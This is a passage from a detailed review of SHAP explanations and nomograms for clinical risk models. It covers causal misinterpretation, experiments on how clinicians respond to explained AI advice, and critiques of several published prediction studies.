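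Conversely, a predictor can get credit that belongs to several others. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, a page in the SHAP software documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulate customers deciding whether to renew a subscription. Advertising has no effect on renewal, but the company spends more on advertising to customers who use the product a lot or have recently upgraded, and these customers are more likely to renew. Advertising is still among the top three predictors by SHAP value. XGBoost tends to produce simple models, and the model is simpler if it uses advertising as a summary of usage and upgrades.

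Dillon and colleagues use a version of the SHAP bar chart that groups predictors with overlapping information about the outcome, so readers can at least see that a short bar may belong to an informative predictor. A more direct check is to refit the model without the predictor and evaluate it on new patients. In the first row of the table, the two tests together explain 25% of the variance in the outcome. Leaving out test 2 does not change this figure, and leaving out test 1 reduces it only to 20%. Refitting without one predictor measures only what it adds to the others, so one should also try leaving out both.

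Testing on new patients also matters because a useless predictor can have large SHAP values if the model has fitted noise in its training data. Those values would still correctly describe what the model does.

### Would changing the predictor change the patient's outcome?

The term "interventional SHAP value" may suggest that the values describe the effects of medical interventions. They describe the effect of changing the numbers that go into the model. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, show how different the two can be, using simulated patients for whom they know every cause. The outcome is kidney disease, and their diagram has three parts:

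- smoking → hypertension → kidney disease
- age → kidney disease, with both age and kidney disease → admission to hospital
- diabetes → kidney disease, and diabetes → insulin prescription

Carriero and colleagues trained an XGBoost model for hospital inpatients on 20,000 simulated patients and tested it on another 100,000. The model uses smoking, hypertension, age and insulin prescription, but diabetes was not recorded. The AUC was 0.80 and the calibration was good, so the model is sound by the usual standards. They then computed TreeSHAP values for all the training patients, using a random 5,000 of them as the reference population.

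| Predictor | True effect on kidney disease | What the SHAP values showed |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin prescription | None | Ranked first, raises the prediction |
| Age | Raises the risk | Lowers the prediction |
| Smoking | Raises the risk through hypertension | Ranked last |

Insulin ranked first because it identifies patients with diabetes. If the model had included diabetes itself, insulin would probably have become unimportant. A doctor who stopped prescribing insulin because of this chart would not prevent kidney disease and would probably harm patients.

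Smoking ranked last because it acts through hypertension. Once the model knows whether a patient has hypertension, smoking adds little.

The reversed effect of age comes from looking only at people in hospital. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 younger people and 100 of 1,000 older people have kidney disease. Everyone with kidney disease goes to hospital, along with 10% of the other younger people and 50% of the other older people, who have more reasons to be there. The hospital then has 145 younger patients, of whom 34% have kidney disease, and 550 older patients, of whom 18% do. Older age doubles the risk in the population but is associated with a lower risk in the hospital. Epidemiologists call this collider bias, because two arrows in the diagram meet at admission.

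The negative effect of age correctly describes hospital patients and helps the model predict in similar hospitals. Carriero and colleagues therefore warn against using SHAP plots to judge whether a model makes medical sense. An effect whose direction contradicts medical knowledge can be a mistake in the model, but it can also result from which patients are in the data.

They designed the simulation to produce these three problems, so it doesn't show how common such problems are in real models. The problems are easy to explain here because there are only four predictors and the diagram is known. A reader faced with a hundred predictors and no diagram would not know which effects to distrust.

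### The Table 2 fallacy

A logistic regression fitted to the same patients would have much the same problems as a machine learning model explained with SHAP, and so would its nomogram. Epidemiologists use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for reading every regression coefficient as the effect of changing that predictor, because Table 2 of a research paper typically lists all the coefficients. Carriero and colleagues explain that the assumptions behind a causal reading usually hold for one predictor at most.

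Each coefficient compares patients who are the same on all the other predictors in the model. Suppose smoking raises systolic pressure by 10 mmHg and affects the risk in no other way, and each mmHg adds 0.02 to the log-odds. In a model that includes pressure, the coefficient for smoking is zero, because it compares smokers and non-smokers with equal pressure. In a model without pressure, it is about 0.2, which is closer to what a smoker considering quitting wants to know. A single nomogram cannot estimate the effects of both smoking and pressure, because the developer has to leave pressure out for the first and include it for the second.

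*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) collects real examples, including the PREDICT model, which estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease and was built on data from more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, has a blood pressure of 120 and takes drugs to lower it, the model gives a risk of 15%. Changing only the drug entry to "no" lowers the estimate to 11%. A nomogram of this model would therefore add points to her risk score for taking the drugs.

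Doctors prescribe the drugs to people with a history of hypertension, which itself raises the risk but is not in the model. The drugs are therefore probably not the reason for the higher risk.

Selection and intermediate steps also produce misleading associations in real data. Several models for patients with heart conditions associate obesity with lower mortality. One explanation is that patients who developed a heart condition without being obese often had another, more dangerous cause. In a British study of 17 million adults, a model that included respiratory diseases associated smoking with a lower risk of death from COVID-19. The researchers warned against a causal reading, but according to van Geloven and colleagues, France nearly excluded smokers from its policies for protecting vulnerable people.

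### Prediction under intervention

To decide on a treatment, a doctor and patient would ideally know the patient's risk both with and without it. Van Geloven and colleagues call estimating these two risks "prediction under interventions". Switching an input of an ordinary model from "yes" to "no" does not provide them, as the PREDICT example shows.

Two shortcuts also fail. A developer could fit the model only to untreated patients, but these tend to be healthier, so the model would again predict a risk of about 11% for the woman in the example. If the developer instead ignored treatment, the model would predict risk under the care that patients were receiving at the time. One such model predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. Sending these patients home because of that prediction would have removed the care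 that lowered their risk.

To build a model that can answer the treatment question, the developer has to say exactly which treatment options the two risks refer to and for which patients. The data must include the reasons some patients got the treatment and others did not, and the analysis must adjust for those reasons without adjusting for consequences of the treatment. A randomised trial avoids much of this difficulty because it assigns treatment at random.

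Dillon and colleagues demonstrate one method for data without randomisation, called double machine learning:

1. Predict the treatment from everything that could influence both the treatment and the outcome.
2. Predict the outcome from the same information.
3. Test whether the part of the treatment that step 1 could not predict is related to the part of the outcome that step 2 could not predict.

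In their simulation, this method correctly found no evidence that advertising affects renewal (p = 0.85), although advertising had been among the top three predictors by SHAP value. The method worked because the data included everything that influenced advertising. It would not have been enough to estimate the effect of discounts, which sales staff gave to customers who seemed to have little need for the product. Nobody had measured that need, so discounts were associated with fewer renewals in the SHAP values, although they actually increased renewals slightly.

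SHAP values did match the true effect of one predictor, the state of the economy, which was unrelated to the other predictors and to any unmeasured factors. Few predictors in a clinical data set are this independent. Age, blood pressure, diabetes and medication tend to be correlated. An analysis that correctly estimates the effect of medication still does not give the other rulers on the nomogram a causal meaning.

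## What do clinicians do when they are shown these explanations?

Clinicians generally prefer a prediction with a SHAP chart to a prediction alone, and in some experiments they follow the advice more closely when it comes with one. There is much less evidence that they understand the chart, and hardly any that it leads them to better decisions.

This is partly because opinions are easy to collect. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites a review of 213 cardiac studies. Almost half did not evaluate their explanations, and only 11% relied on feedback from health professionals. The feedback can also be limited. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one institution gave SHAP explanations average ratings of 3.6 to 4.6. The researchers rightly decline to treat these ratings as evidence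 of clinical benefit.

### Following the advice

Experiments often measure how far people follow a model with the weight of advice. The clinician makes a first estimate, sees the model's advice and then makes a second estimate:

weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A doctor who first estimates 30%, sees a prediction of 50% and changes the estimate to 40% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it completely gives 1.

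*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience of prescribing blood products before surgery. They read vignettes (short case descriptions) and made a decision before and after seeing a decision support system's advice. The advice came in three formats: the result only, the result with SHAP, and the result with SHAP and a clinical explanation. Each format had six vignettes, and the order of the formats varied between clinicians.

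| | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, all 63 | about 0.50 | about 0.61 | about 0.73 |
| Faculty (11 senior doctors) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows (9) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents (43) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Trust score (out of 40) | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The explanations most changed how closely the senior doctors followed the advice. They gave the bare result little weight, but when shown the fullest explanation, they followed the advice as closely as the residents did. The differences among fellows could be due to chance (p = 0.135), but there were only nine fellows, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

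Across all the clinicians, those who trusted the system more tended to follow its advice more, but trust and behaviour did not always rise together. Among the 20 clinicians from surgical departments, the trust score rose from 25.1 to 30.9, much as it did for everyone else, but weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, a change that could well be chance (p = 0.67). In the emergency department, weight of advice almost doubled, from 0.43 to 0.83. A trust questionnaire alone would have been misleading about the surgical group.

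The third format contained both the SHAP values and a clinical explanation, so the experiment shows that a clinical explanation adds something to SHAP. It did not test whether clinicians do better with words than with SHAP values, although the results are sometimes taken to mean that they do. Testing whether SHAP adds anything to a clinical explanation would have required a fourth format with the result and the clinical explanation alone.

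A higher weight of advice is also not necessarily an improvement. The study compared acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, none of which shows whether the second decision was better than the first. If it had been a mistake to change the invented model's intercept, which raised the example patient's risk from 52.5% to 75.0%, the SHAP values would not reveal the error. A doctor who first estimated 50% would move to 62.5% with a weight of advice of 0.50 and to 68% with a weight of 0.73, so a doctor who found the explanation more convincing would end up further from the correct 52.5%.

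### Two earlier trials without an effect

In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023), 32 physicians in Vienna used the records of 59 critically ill patients to estimate their chances of survival. The physicians believed they were using two AI systems, only one of which explained its advice. In fact, both systems gave the same predetermined survival probability for each patient, and the system a physician saw was chosen at random.

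The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the explanation and 0.35 without it (p = 0.115), so physicians did not follow the advice more when it was explained. They did not change their estimate in 30% of cases, and typically moved halfway towards the advice in the rest. When Laxar and colleagues asked them months later how much they had trusted each system, those who remembered gave the system with explanations a median of 7 out of 10 and the one without them a median of 4.

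The explanation in this trial was a fake chart that listed real and invented factors with randomly generated values. Some physicians questioned what they saw, and Laxar and colleagues think this may have made them sceptical of the advice. The trial is therefore poor evidence about the effect of an accurate SHAP chart. It is better evidence about trust ratings, because a chart of random values still received a 7.

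In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to each prescribe fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) in 16 cases of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a simple display of which predictors mattered most.

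The AI recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml per hour compared with no advice, and by 85 ml per hour when it came with an explanation. The shift in the vasopressor dose was the same with and without the explanation. The doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5, and those who rated them higher did not follow the explained recommendations more closely. Some commented that the predictors in the explanation did not seem physiologically plausible. Because there is no agreed best dose in sepsis, the trial could measure how much the recommendations changed the doctors' doses but not whether the doses improved.

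Doctors may have a fair idea of how much a system influences them without knowing how much its explanation contributed. In the Vienna trial, physicians' ratings of the software's influence agreed well with their actual weight of advice (a correlation of 0.81). Nagendran and colleagues asked specifically about the explanation and found no such agreement.

Both trials are older than the one with blood products, and neither used SHAP charts, so they don't directly contradict it. The results could be reconciled if an explanation makes advice more persuasive only when it agrees with what the clinician already believes. The complaints in both trials are consistent with this idea, but none of the three experiments tested it.

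### What clinicians like

When clinicians choose between explanation methods, SHAP usually wins. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, to judge predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed to go to hospital. Every case came with three explanations:

- a SHAP chart of a boosted-tree model
- a small decision tree that imitated the same model for patients similar to the one in question
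- a Bayesian network, a separate model that represents how the predictors depend on one another

The five infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP in 72% of cases. The five emergency doctors preferred it in 44% and the tree in 36%. One emergency doctor said the tree resembled the flow charts they already had in their heads. Two clinicians explained their reasoning aloud while they worked, and both averaged 17 seconds on a SHAP chart, compared with over 30 on a tree. SHAP was the quickest to read, but this only helps if clinicians read it correctly.

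Haas and colleagues interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. All 15 saw the same patient's predicted risk of sudden worsening of heart failure, explained in three ways: SHAP, counterfactual explanations based on changes in the blood results, and "anchors", which are rules that give the conditions leading to the prediction. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first. They liked the bars, the colours and the quick overview, and ten said that the explanation agreed with their own clinical reasoning.

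However, seven of the 15 were unsure what the SHAP values meant. One cardiologist said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." A brief explanation from the interviewer cleared up the confusion about labels and units, but doctors on a ward would not have that help. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, which describes a tool for the nerve disease ALS, also concludes that clinicians may not understand SHAP values well enough without a spoken explanation.

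In the interviews, one nurse also wanted the chart to show the normal range of each blood test, and one cardiologist wanted it to show how the values had changed over time. A nomogram's ruler would at least have room for a normal range. More worryingly, a cardiologist said he would take the chart into account when dosing medication, although SHAP values do not show what a treatment would do.

### Finding the longest bar

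Most people can find the longest bar in a SHAP chart, but far fewer can say what its length means, according to an experiment by Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*. They showed 94 members of the public and 69 medical students predictions from QCancer, a regression model that British family doctors can use to estimate the risk of cancer.

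Some explanations were SHAP charts. Others used a simpler method called Occlusion-1, which resets one predictor to a baseline value, leaves the others unchanged and reports how much the risk falls. The baseline was a healthy 40-year-old non-smoker of the same sex. One fictitious patient was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, loss of appetite and difficulty swallowing, whose predicted risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet was 31.9%. Occlusion-1 gave these values:

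| Predictor | Effect on risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | +30.8 |
| Age 65 | +28.7 |
| Indigestion | +22.1 |
| Heavy smoking | +17.7 |
| Loss of appetite | +11.3 |
| Body mass index 30.6 | −2.2 |

Each number has a clear meaning, but together they add up to 108 percentage points when the risk is only 31.9%. The predictors reinforce one another on the probability scale, so removing any one of the first few takes away most of the risk. SHAP values would add up correctly, but their definition is much harder to explain.

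Participants first named the most important predictor, and 72% of the public and 86% of the students got at least three out of four right. They then chose the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. For SHAP charts, the estimated success rates were about 32% for the public and 24% for the students. For Occlusion-1, they were about 24% and 39%, and only the students' 39% was reliably better than guessing. Yet participants rated their understanding of the SHAP charts at about 6 out of 10.

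The test may have been too hard. The correct description of SHAP called it a "representative importance" based on "different configurations" of the other predictors, which even someone who knew Shapley's formula might hesitate to choose. But one wrong answer was that the percentage is the portion of the risk associated with the predictor, and a clinician who believes this will misread any SHAP chart with negative bars.

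Rago and colleagues also tried to separate the content of an explanation from its format by presenting Occlusion-1 both as a chart and as a list of sentences. People said they understood the sentences better than the SHAP charts, by 0.8 points out of 10 among the public and 0.7 among the students. The Occlusion-1 charts had no clear advantage over SHAP charts in either group, which suggests that people were responding to the sentences more than to the simpler method. The results for trust were less consistent, as the public favoured the sentences over SHAP and the students favoured the Occlusion-1 charts.

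Rago and colleagues did not include a version of SHAP in words because they could not see how to write one that was both faithful and readable, so the separation is incomplete. If wording matters this much, it could also partly explain why the clinical explanations succeeded in the blood-product vignettes.

### Agreeing with wrong predictions

Bergomi and colleagues chose cases so that half of the model's predictions were wrong. The clinicians knew that some were wrong, but not which ones. They still agreed with 86% of the predictions. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones (36 of 50).

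This looks like over-reliance, also called automation bias, but the experiment cannot show that explanations caused it. Clinicians always saw all three explanations before saying whether they agreed, with no comparison group that saw none. The five correct predictions always came first, which may have built trust. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and some of those patients were probably borderline. The three clinicians who were familiar with AI agreed less often than average, in 70% to 80% of cases, but ten clinicians are too few to say much about who is most at risk of over-reliance.

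*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* reports a 2026 experiment that compared decisions made with no explanation to decisions made with one of eight versions of Shapley values. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, deciding each time whether the case was risky. The cases came from five data sets. Only one was medical, and it covered the health of pregnant women.

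None of the eight versions made decisions reliably more accurate. The odds of a correct decision were between 0.76 and 1.19 times the odds without an explanation, and all these differences could be due to chance. However, several versions made participants more confident. With conditional Shapley values, the odds of reporting greater confidence were 1.58 times as high as without an explanation.

Explanations increased confidence a little less consistently than the experiment's summary suggests. For the ordinary interventional version, the ratio was only 1.11 and could be due to chance. It is more troubling that the two versions with the largest effects on confidence, the conditional one and one that used counterfactual cases as its reference, were also the least accurately computed. To save time, the system estimated all the Shapley values with a trained model instead of calculating them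 in full. For these two versions, the estimated top predictor matched the one from the fuller calculation only 63% and 53% of the time.

Technical measures of explanation quality did not predict which versions people would find clear. Explanations that concentrated on a few predictors, which designers usually consider easier to understand, were associated with lower confidence. The cases were mostly financial, so the figures may not apply in a clinic. But doctors also have to tell good predictions from bad ones, and an explanation that raises their confidence without helping them do so is a disadvantage.

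Explanations may also do harm outside tabular data. DHInsights (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care doctors and lay people diagnosed skin lesions from images, and adding an explanation to the AI's prediction did more harm than good in some situations.

### How well do people read nomograms?

A nomogram adds a source of error that SHAP charts don't have, because the reader has to work out the prediction. On the invented model's nomogram, reading each of the three rulers one point too high would raise the example patient's risk from 52.5% to 54.3%, and reading each five points too high would raise it to 61.3%. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. A mistake in adding the points can be far worse, since 10 extra points have the same effect whether they come from misreading a ruler or from the addition.

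Reading also takes time. *What is the quickest scoring system to predict percutaneous nephrolithotomy outcomes?* timed three tools that predict whether keyhole surgery will clear a patient's kidney stones:

| Tool | Mean time (seconds) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Guy's stone score | 28 | 0.653 |
| CROES nomogram | 213 | 0.641 |
| STONE score | 301 | 0.563 |

The differences in AUC could be due to chance, so the three extra minutes the nomogram took brought no measurable benefit over Guy's score. The rulers may not be why it took longer. The slowest tool was a point score with no rulers, so much of the time probably went into collecting the information each tool needs.

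*On Risk Estimation versus Risk Stratification in Early Prostate Cancer* says that nomograms predict better than expert clinicians. This claim is about the regression model behind the chart, so it would be just as true of an online calculator running the same model. It does not show that a doctor with a printed nomogram gets the right number from it.

Seeing a model's estimate can help clinicians a lot, whatever the display. In *Understanding of prognosis in non-metastatic prostate cancer*, Thurtle, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) showed 12 vignettes to 190 prostate cancer specialists and other professionals. Without help, their estimates of the risk of dying from the cancer within 15 years were on average 1.9 times those of PREDICT Prostate, an online model. Their estimates of how much radical treatment, such as surgery, would improve survival were 5.4 times the model's.

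Clinicians who saw the model's estimates were less likely to recommend radical treatment in 11 of the 12 vignettes, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. For one 75-year-old man, the average likelihood of recommending it fell from 32.5% to 19.1%. Most of the clinicians nevertheless said the estimates were similar to what they had expected.

Every participant saw six vignettes without the model's estimates and then six with them, so practice or tiredness could have contributed to the difference. Thurtle and colleagues also compared the clinicians' estimates with the model's, not with real patients' outcomes. Still, the model had performed well in tests on large groups of patients, and a fivefold overestimate of the benefit of treatment is hard to attribute to errors in the model.

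Family doctors also seem to respond to a prediction without an explanation. Rago and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which British family doctors saw QCancer's estimates. The doctors' inclination to refer the patient changed in 26% of cases, and their decision switched in 3%. The changed decisions were more consistent with clinical guidelines, so this is one of the few results about whether decisions improved, not just whether they changed. In a follow-up, Pálfi and colleagues added a chart of how much each predictor contributed, based on the regression coefficients. The chart did not increase the doctors' trust in the algorithm or their use of it. It resembled Van Belle and Van Calster's contribution chart more than anything else in these experiments, so a nomogram may not be more persuasive than SHAP just because the model behind it is simpler.

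### Testing nomograms against SHAP plots

None of the experiments above compares a nomogram with a SHAP plot of the same model. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* comes closest. Some participants got advice from the Centor score, which gives points for signs such as fever and swollen glands in the neck, while others got advice from an AI model with supporting information. Average agreement with the advice was 0.42 for the Centor score, 0.63 for the AI model with the contribution of each predictor, and 0.76 for the AI model with examples of similar cases. But the Centor score and the AI model can give different advice about the same patient, so participants may have been responding to the advice rather than to how it was presented.

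A fair trial would use one additive model, such as a logistic regression, for all clinicians. Its SHAP values and nomogram points convert into each other exactly, so any difference in the results would come from the display. Researchers would randomly assign each clinician to one of four groups. One group would see only the calculated risk, and the other three would also see either a nomogram marked with the patient's values, a SHAP waterfall plot, or a short written explanation. Every group would see the calculated risk so that mistakes in reading it off a chart wouldn't affect the comparison.

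The clinicians would estimate each patient's risk and choose a treatment before and after seeing the advice. Some of the advice should be wrong, with some errors easier to spot than others. If someone entered the example patient's pressure as 250 instead of 150, the predicted risk would rise to 89.1%, and pressure would get a SHAP value of 2.30, shown as by far the longest bar. The nomogram's pressure ruler ends at 180, so 250 could not be marked on it. Either display might alert the doctor. A wrong intercept would be much harder to notice, because it changes neither the SHAP values nor the patient's points.

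The main result would be how close clinicians' second estimates were to the correct risks, analysed separately for sound and faulty advice. A good explanation should lead clinicians to give more weight to sound advice and less to faulty advice. Averaging the two could hide the fact that a display makes clinicians agree with all advice.

The trial would also need questions with right answers, and they should not all favour one display. For example, a reader can use the nomogram to work out what the risk would be if the pressure were 130 (42.6%). The SHAP plot is better suited to a question about what sets this patient apart from the average patient, because it shows diabetes with the longest bar. Participants could rate trust and clarity last, so that the ratings would not influence their other answers.

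Such a trial would have to be larger than most trials so far. In the blood-product vignettes, the weight of advice varied between clinicians with a standard deviation of about 0.33. At that level of variation, a trial would need about 170 clinicians per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between two groups. Letting each clinician use several displays would reduce the number needed, but what they learned from one display could affect how they read the next.

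Testing how well people read a printed nomogram by hand needs a separate, smaller experiment. *Comparison of three techniques using the Parkland Formula to aid fluid resuscitation* (Theron, Bodger and Williams, 2014) offers a design. In that trial, 28 participants made 252 calculations of how much fluid a patient with burns needs, using pen and paper, an electronic calculator or a nomogram, and the researchers compared accuracy and speed. In a similar experiment with a risk nomogram, the correct answer would be the risk given by the regression equation, and researchers could count how often a misreading puts a patient on the wrong side of a treatment threshold.

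## How do clinical studies combine the two, and what should they report?

Researchers who publish both a nomogram and a SHAP plot combine them in three main ways. They show the same regression in both figures, draw the nomogram for a regression and compute SHAP values for a different model, or use SHAP values to choose the predictors or cut-offs for a new nomogram. Readers need to know which approach was used before comparing the figures, because the two may be based on different models.

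### One regression shown both ways

In *Machine learning-based early prediction of severe pneumonia risk in hospitalized leukemia patients*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used data on 2,978 patients, 2,429 from one Chinese hospital and 549 from another. They compared eight types of model and chose a logistic regression with seven predictors. Its AUC was 0.828 in held-out patients from the first hospital and 0.801 at the second. The nomogram and the SHAP plots both explain this regression.

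Age comes first in the SHAP ranking, followed by prothrombin time activity, which measures clotting, and RDW-SD, which measures how much red blood cells vary in size. A reader could have worked this out without SHAP software. If a predictor is roughly normally distributed, its average distance from the mean is about 0.6 times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data). Multiplying that distance by the size of the coefficient gives an estimate of the mean absolute SHAP value:

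| Predictor | Coefficient | Interquartile range | Estimated mean absolute SHAP value | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | −0.065 | 29 | 1.1 | 0.95 |
| Prothrombin time activity (%) | −0.045 | 22 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| RDW-SD (fL) | −0.029 | 13 | 0.2 | 0.30 |

The estimates are rough, but the order is right. SHAP makes it easier to see how a patient differs from the average patient. SHAP uses the same coefficients, so it adds no new evidence that these predictors matter.

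Huang and colleagues use their SHAP plot to report an interaction between age and RDW-SD, in which young patients with a high RDW-SD have an especially high risk. But the regression has no interaction term, so its SHAP values cannot show one. In the equation, a higher RDW-SD lowers the log-odds by the same amount at every age, so a young patient's predicted risk is lower with a high RDW-SD than with a low one. The colours on the plot may only reflect a correlation between age and RDW-SD.

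The SHAP plots are useful for checking the equation, though. With the printed intercept of −4.614, a typical patient's log-odds would be about −12.8, a risk of 3 in a million, but about 4% of the patients developed severe pneumonia. The SHAP base value is −3.23. An intercept of +4.614 gives log-odds of about −3.5, close to the base value, so the minus sign is probably a misprint. This matters because the paper tells users to check its online calculator against the printed equation.

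Neither figure shows a more serious problem with the training data. Only 71 of the 1,700 patients in the training set (4.2%) had severe pneumonia, so Huang and colleagues used SMOTE, a method that creates artificial patients with the outcome by blending the data of similar real ones, until 49% of the training data had it. A regression fitted to such data predicts risks based on this inflated proportion. If SMOTE changed nothing except this proportion, the predicted odds would be about 22 times too high for every patient, and a patient with a true risk of 4% would have a predicted risk of 48%.

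The Brier score suggests that something like this happened. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The regression scored 0.106 in the held-out patients from the first hospital. Giving every patient the same risk of 3.6%, the proportion who developed severe pneumonia, would have scored 0.034. Huang and colleagues warn that the model needs recalibration before routine use, but a doctor who sees only the nomogram won't see this warning.

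The artificial patients also make the coefficients look more certain than they are. Only six of the 71 real patients with severe pneumonia had cardiac insufficiency. A simple comparison of the real patients would give the coefficient for cardiac insufficiency a standard error of about 0.44, but the published one is 0.209. The paper also gives two different 95% confidence intervals for the AUC at the second hospital, 0.694 to 0.908 and 0.751 to 0.854. The wider one is more believable because that hospital had only 26 cases.

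Some contradictions between a nomogram and a SHAP plot must be mistakes. In an additive model, a predictor that raises the log-odds cannot look protective in a correct SHAP plot on the same scale. In the invented model, for example, the interventional SHAP value for diabetes is always 0.9 higher in a patient with diabetes than in one without it, whatever the reference population. If a published plot shows the opposite, the researchers may have explained a different model or reversed the coding of the predictor or the outcome. The contradiction isn't evidence of an effect that the regression missed.

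A predictor can also have a high SHAP ranking when its coefficient is uncertain. Suppose a laboratory test has a coefficient of 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.11, and its values have a standard deviation of 10. Its mean absolute SHAP value is about 0.40, well above the 0.24 for blood pressure in the invented model. The confidence interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with the test having no effect, but the SHAP value doesn't reflect this because it leaves out the standard error.

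### A nomogram for one model and SHAP values for another

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable prediction of stroke prognosis*, fitted six models to 238 stroke patients at one hospital and tested them on 160 at another. They drew a nomogram for the logistic regression and computed SHAP values for a support vector machine. Smoking is the most influential predictor on the nomogram, but in the SHAP plot it ranks below stroke severity, variation in platelet size and the Barthel Index, a score for managing everyday activities.

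The two models may use smoking differently, but ruler length and mean absolute SHAP value can also rank the predictors of a single model differently. Guo and colleagues changed both the model and the measure, so their figures cannot separate these two explanations. Computing SHAP values for the regression as well would have separated them.

The SHAP plot explains the support vector machine's prediction, not the risk read from the nomogram. A patient with 380 points has a risk of about 80% on the nomogram, but that patient's SHAP values would add up to the support vector machine's prediction, which could be quite different.

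The paper is also inconsistent about how well the two models perform. At the second hospital, the regression's AUC is 0.893 in the results and 0.903 in the discussion, while the support vector machine's is 0.921 in the abstract and 0.916 in the discussion. The difference between them could therefore be anywhere from 0.013 to 0.028. Guo and colleagues also contradict themselves on the Barthel Index, writing that a higher score raises the risk on the nomogram and later that patients with lower scores do worse.

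*A machine learning–based risk prediction framework for atypical hyperplasia and endometrial cancer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same combination but included enough detail to separate the effect of the model from that of the measure. The study included 858 postmenopausal women, 155 of whom had endometrial cancer or atypical hyperplasia, which can precede the cancer. The nomogram explains a logistic regression and the SHAP plots explain a neural network. Both models use the same six predictors.

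Readers can calculate the regression's mean absolute SHAP values from the published coefficients and frequencies. For a yes-or-no predictor, the value is 2 × p × (1 − p) × the size of the coefficient, where p is the proportion of patients who have it. For a predictor with three categories, the value is the average distance, across patients, between each patient's contribution and the mean contribution.

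| Predictor | Length of ruler (log-odds) | Calculated mean absolute SHAP value, regression | Rank in the neural network's SHAP plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endometrial thickness | 2.48 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Raised CA19-9 (a tumour marker) | 1.84 | 0.24 | 4 |
| Raised CA125 (a tumour marker) | 1.71 | 0.17 | 6 |
| Outline of the lesion | 1.56 | 0.39 | 5 |
| Bleeding after menopause | 1.47 | 0.73 | 2 |
| Blood flow signal on ultrasound | 1.36 | 0.51 | 3 |

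The nomogram and the SHAP plot rank the predictors differently. In the nomogram, CA19-9 has the second-longest ruler and bleeding only the fifth-longest. The regression's SHAP values give almost the same order as the neural network's, with only CA19-9 and lesion outline swapped, so most of the difference comes from how importance is measured. It arises because about half the women had bleeding, while only 7% had a raised CA19-9.

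Such agreement between two models is weak evidence that the predictors matter, because both were trained on data from the same 602 women. Li and colleagues had also kept only predictors that passed three selection methods in those women, so neither model could use any others. A pattern that arose by chance or from the way one hospital selects patients for biopsy would show up in both models. Finding similar coefficients at another hospital would be better evidence.

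In the third example, the two models have very different amounts of evidence behind them. He, Liu and Wu (2026), in *Machine learning prediction of postoperative pulmonary embolism*, collected data on 3,494 surgical patients at six hospitals, only 48 of whom had a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). XGBoost had an AUC of 0.925 (95% confidence interval 0.877 to 0.972) in 1,489 patients from three hospitals whose data were not used to develop the model. Only 18 of those patients had an embolism.

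The SHAP plots explain XGBoost, but the nomogram represents a logistic regression, for which He and colleagues report no AUC or calibration. The 0.925 therefore doesn't directly measure the performance of the tool they propose for the bedside. Readers also can't rebuild the nomogram from the published regression table, because the table describes a model with 13 predictors. The nomogram omits four of them, and removing them changes the other coefficients.

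Even the worked example on the nomogram is unclear. It shows a patient with 133 points and an embolism risk of 0.0846%, far below the 1.4% rate among all the patients. But if 0.0846 is a proportion and the percent sign is a mistake, the risk is 8.46%, about six times that rate.

He and colleagues also divided every continuous predictor into two groups, such as operations shorter than 270 minutes and all others. If XGBoost received the predictors in this form, it could distinguish at most 2⁹ = 512 kinds of patient. It could still find interactions, but it could not learn curved relationships between a predictor and the outcome, which are one of the main reasons for using such a model.

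### Using SHAP values to build the nomogram

Chen et al. (2024) used SHAP values to choose both the predictors and their cut-offs. Their data covered 2,982 stroke patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, and 23.6% of these patients died within 30 days. Chen et al. trained LightGBM, a gradient boosting program, on 64 characteristics from the first day in intensive care and kept the ten that ranked highest by SHAP value.

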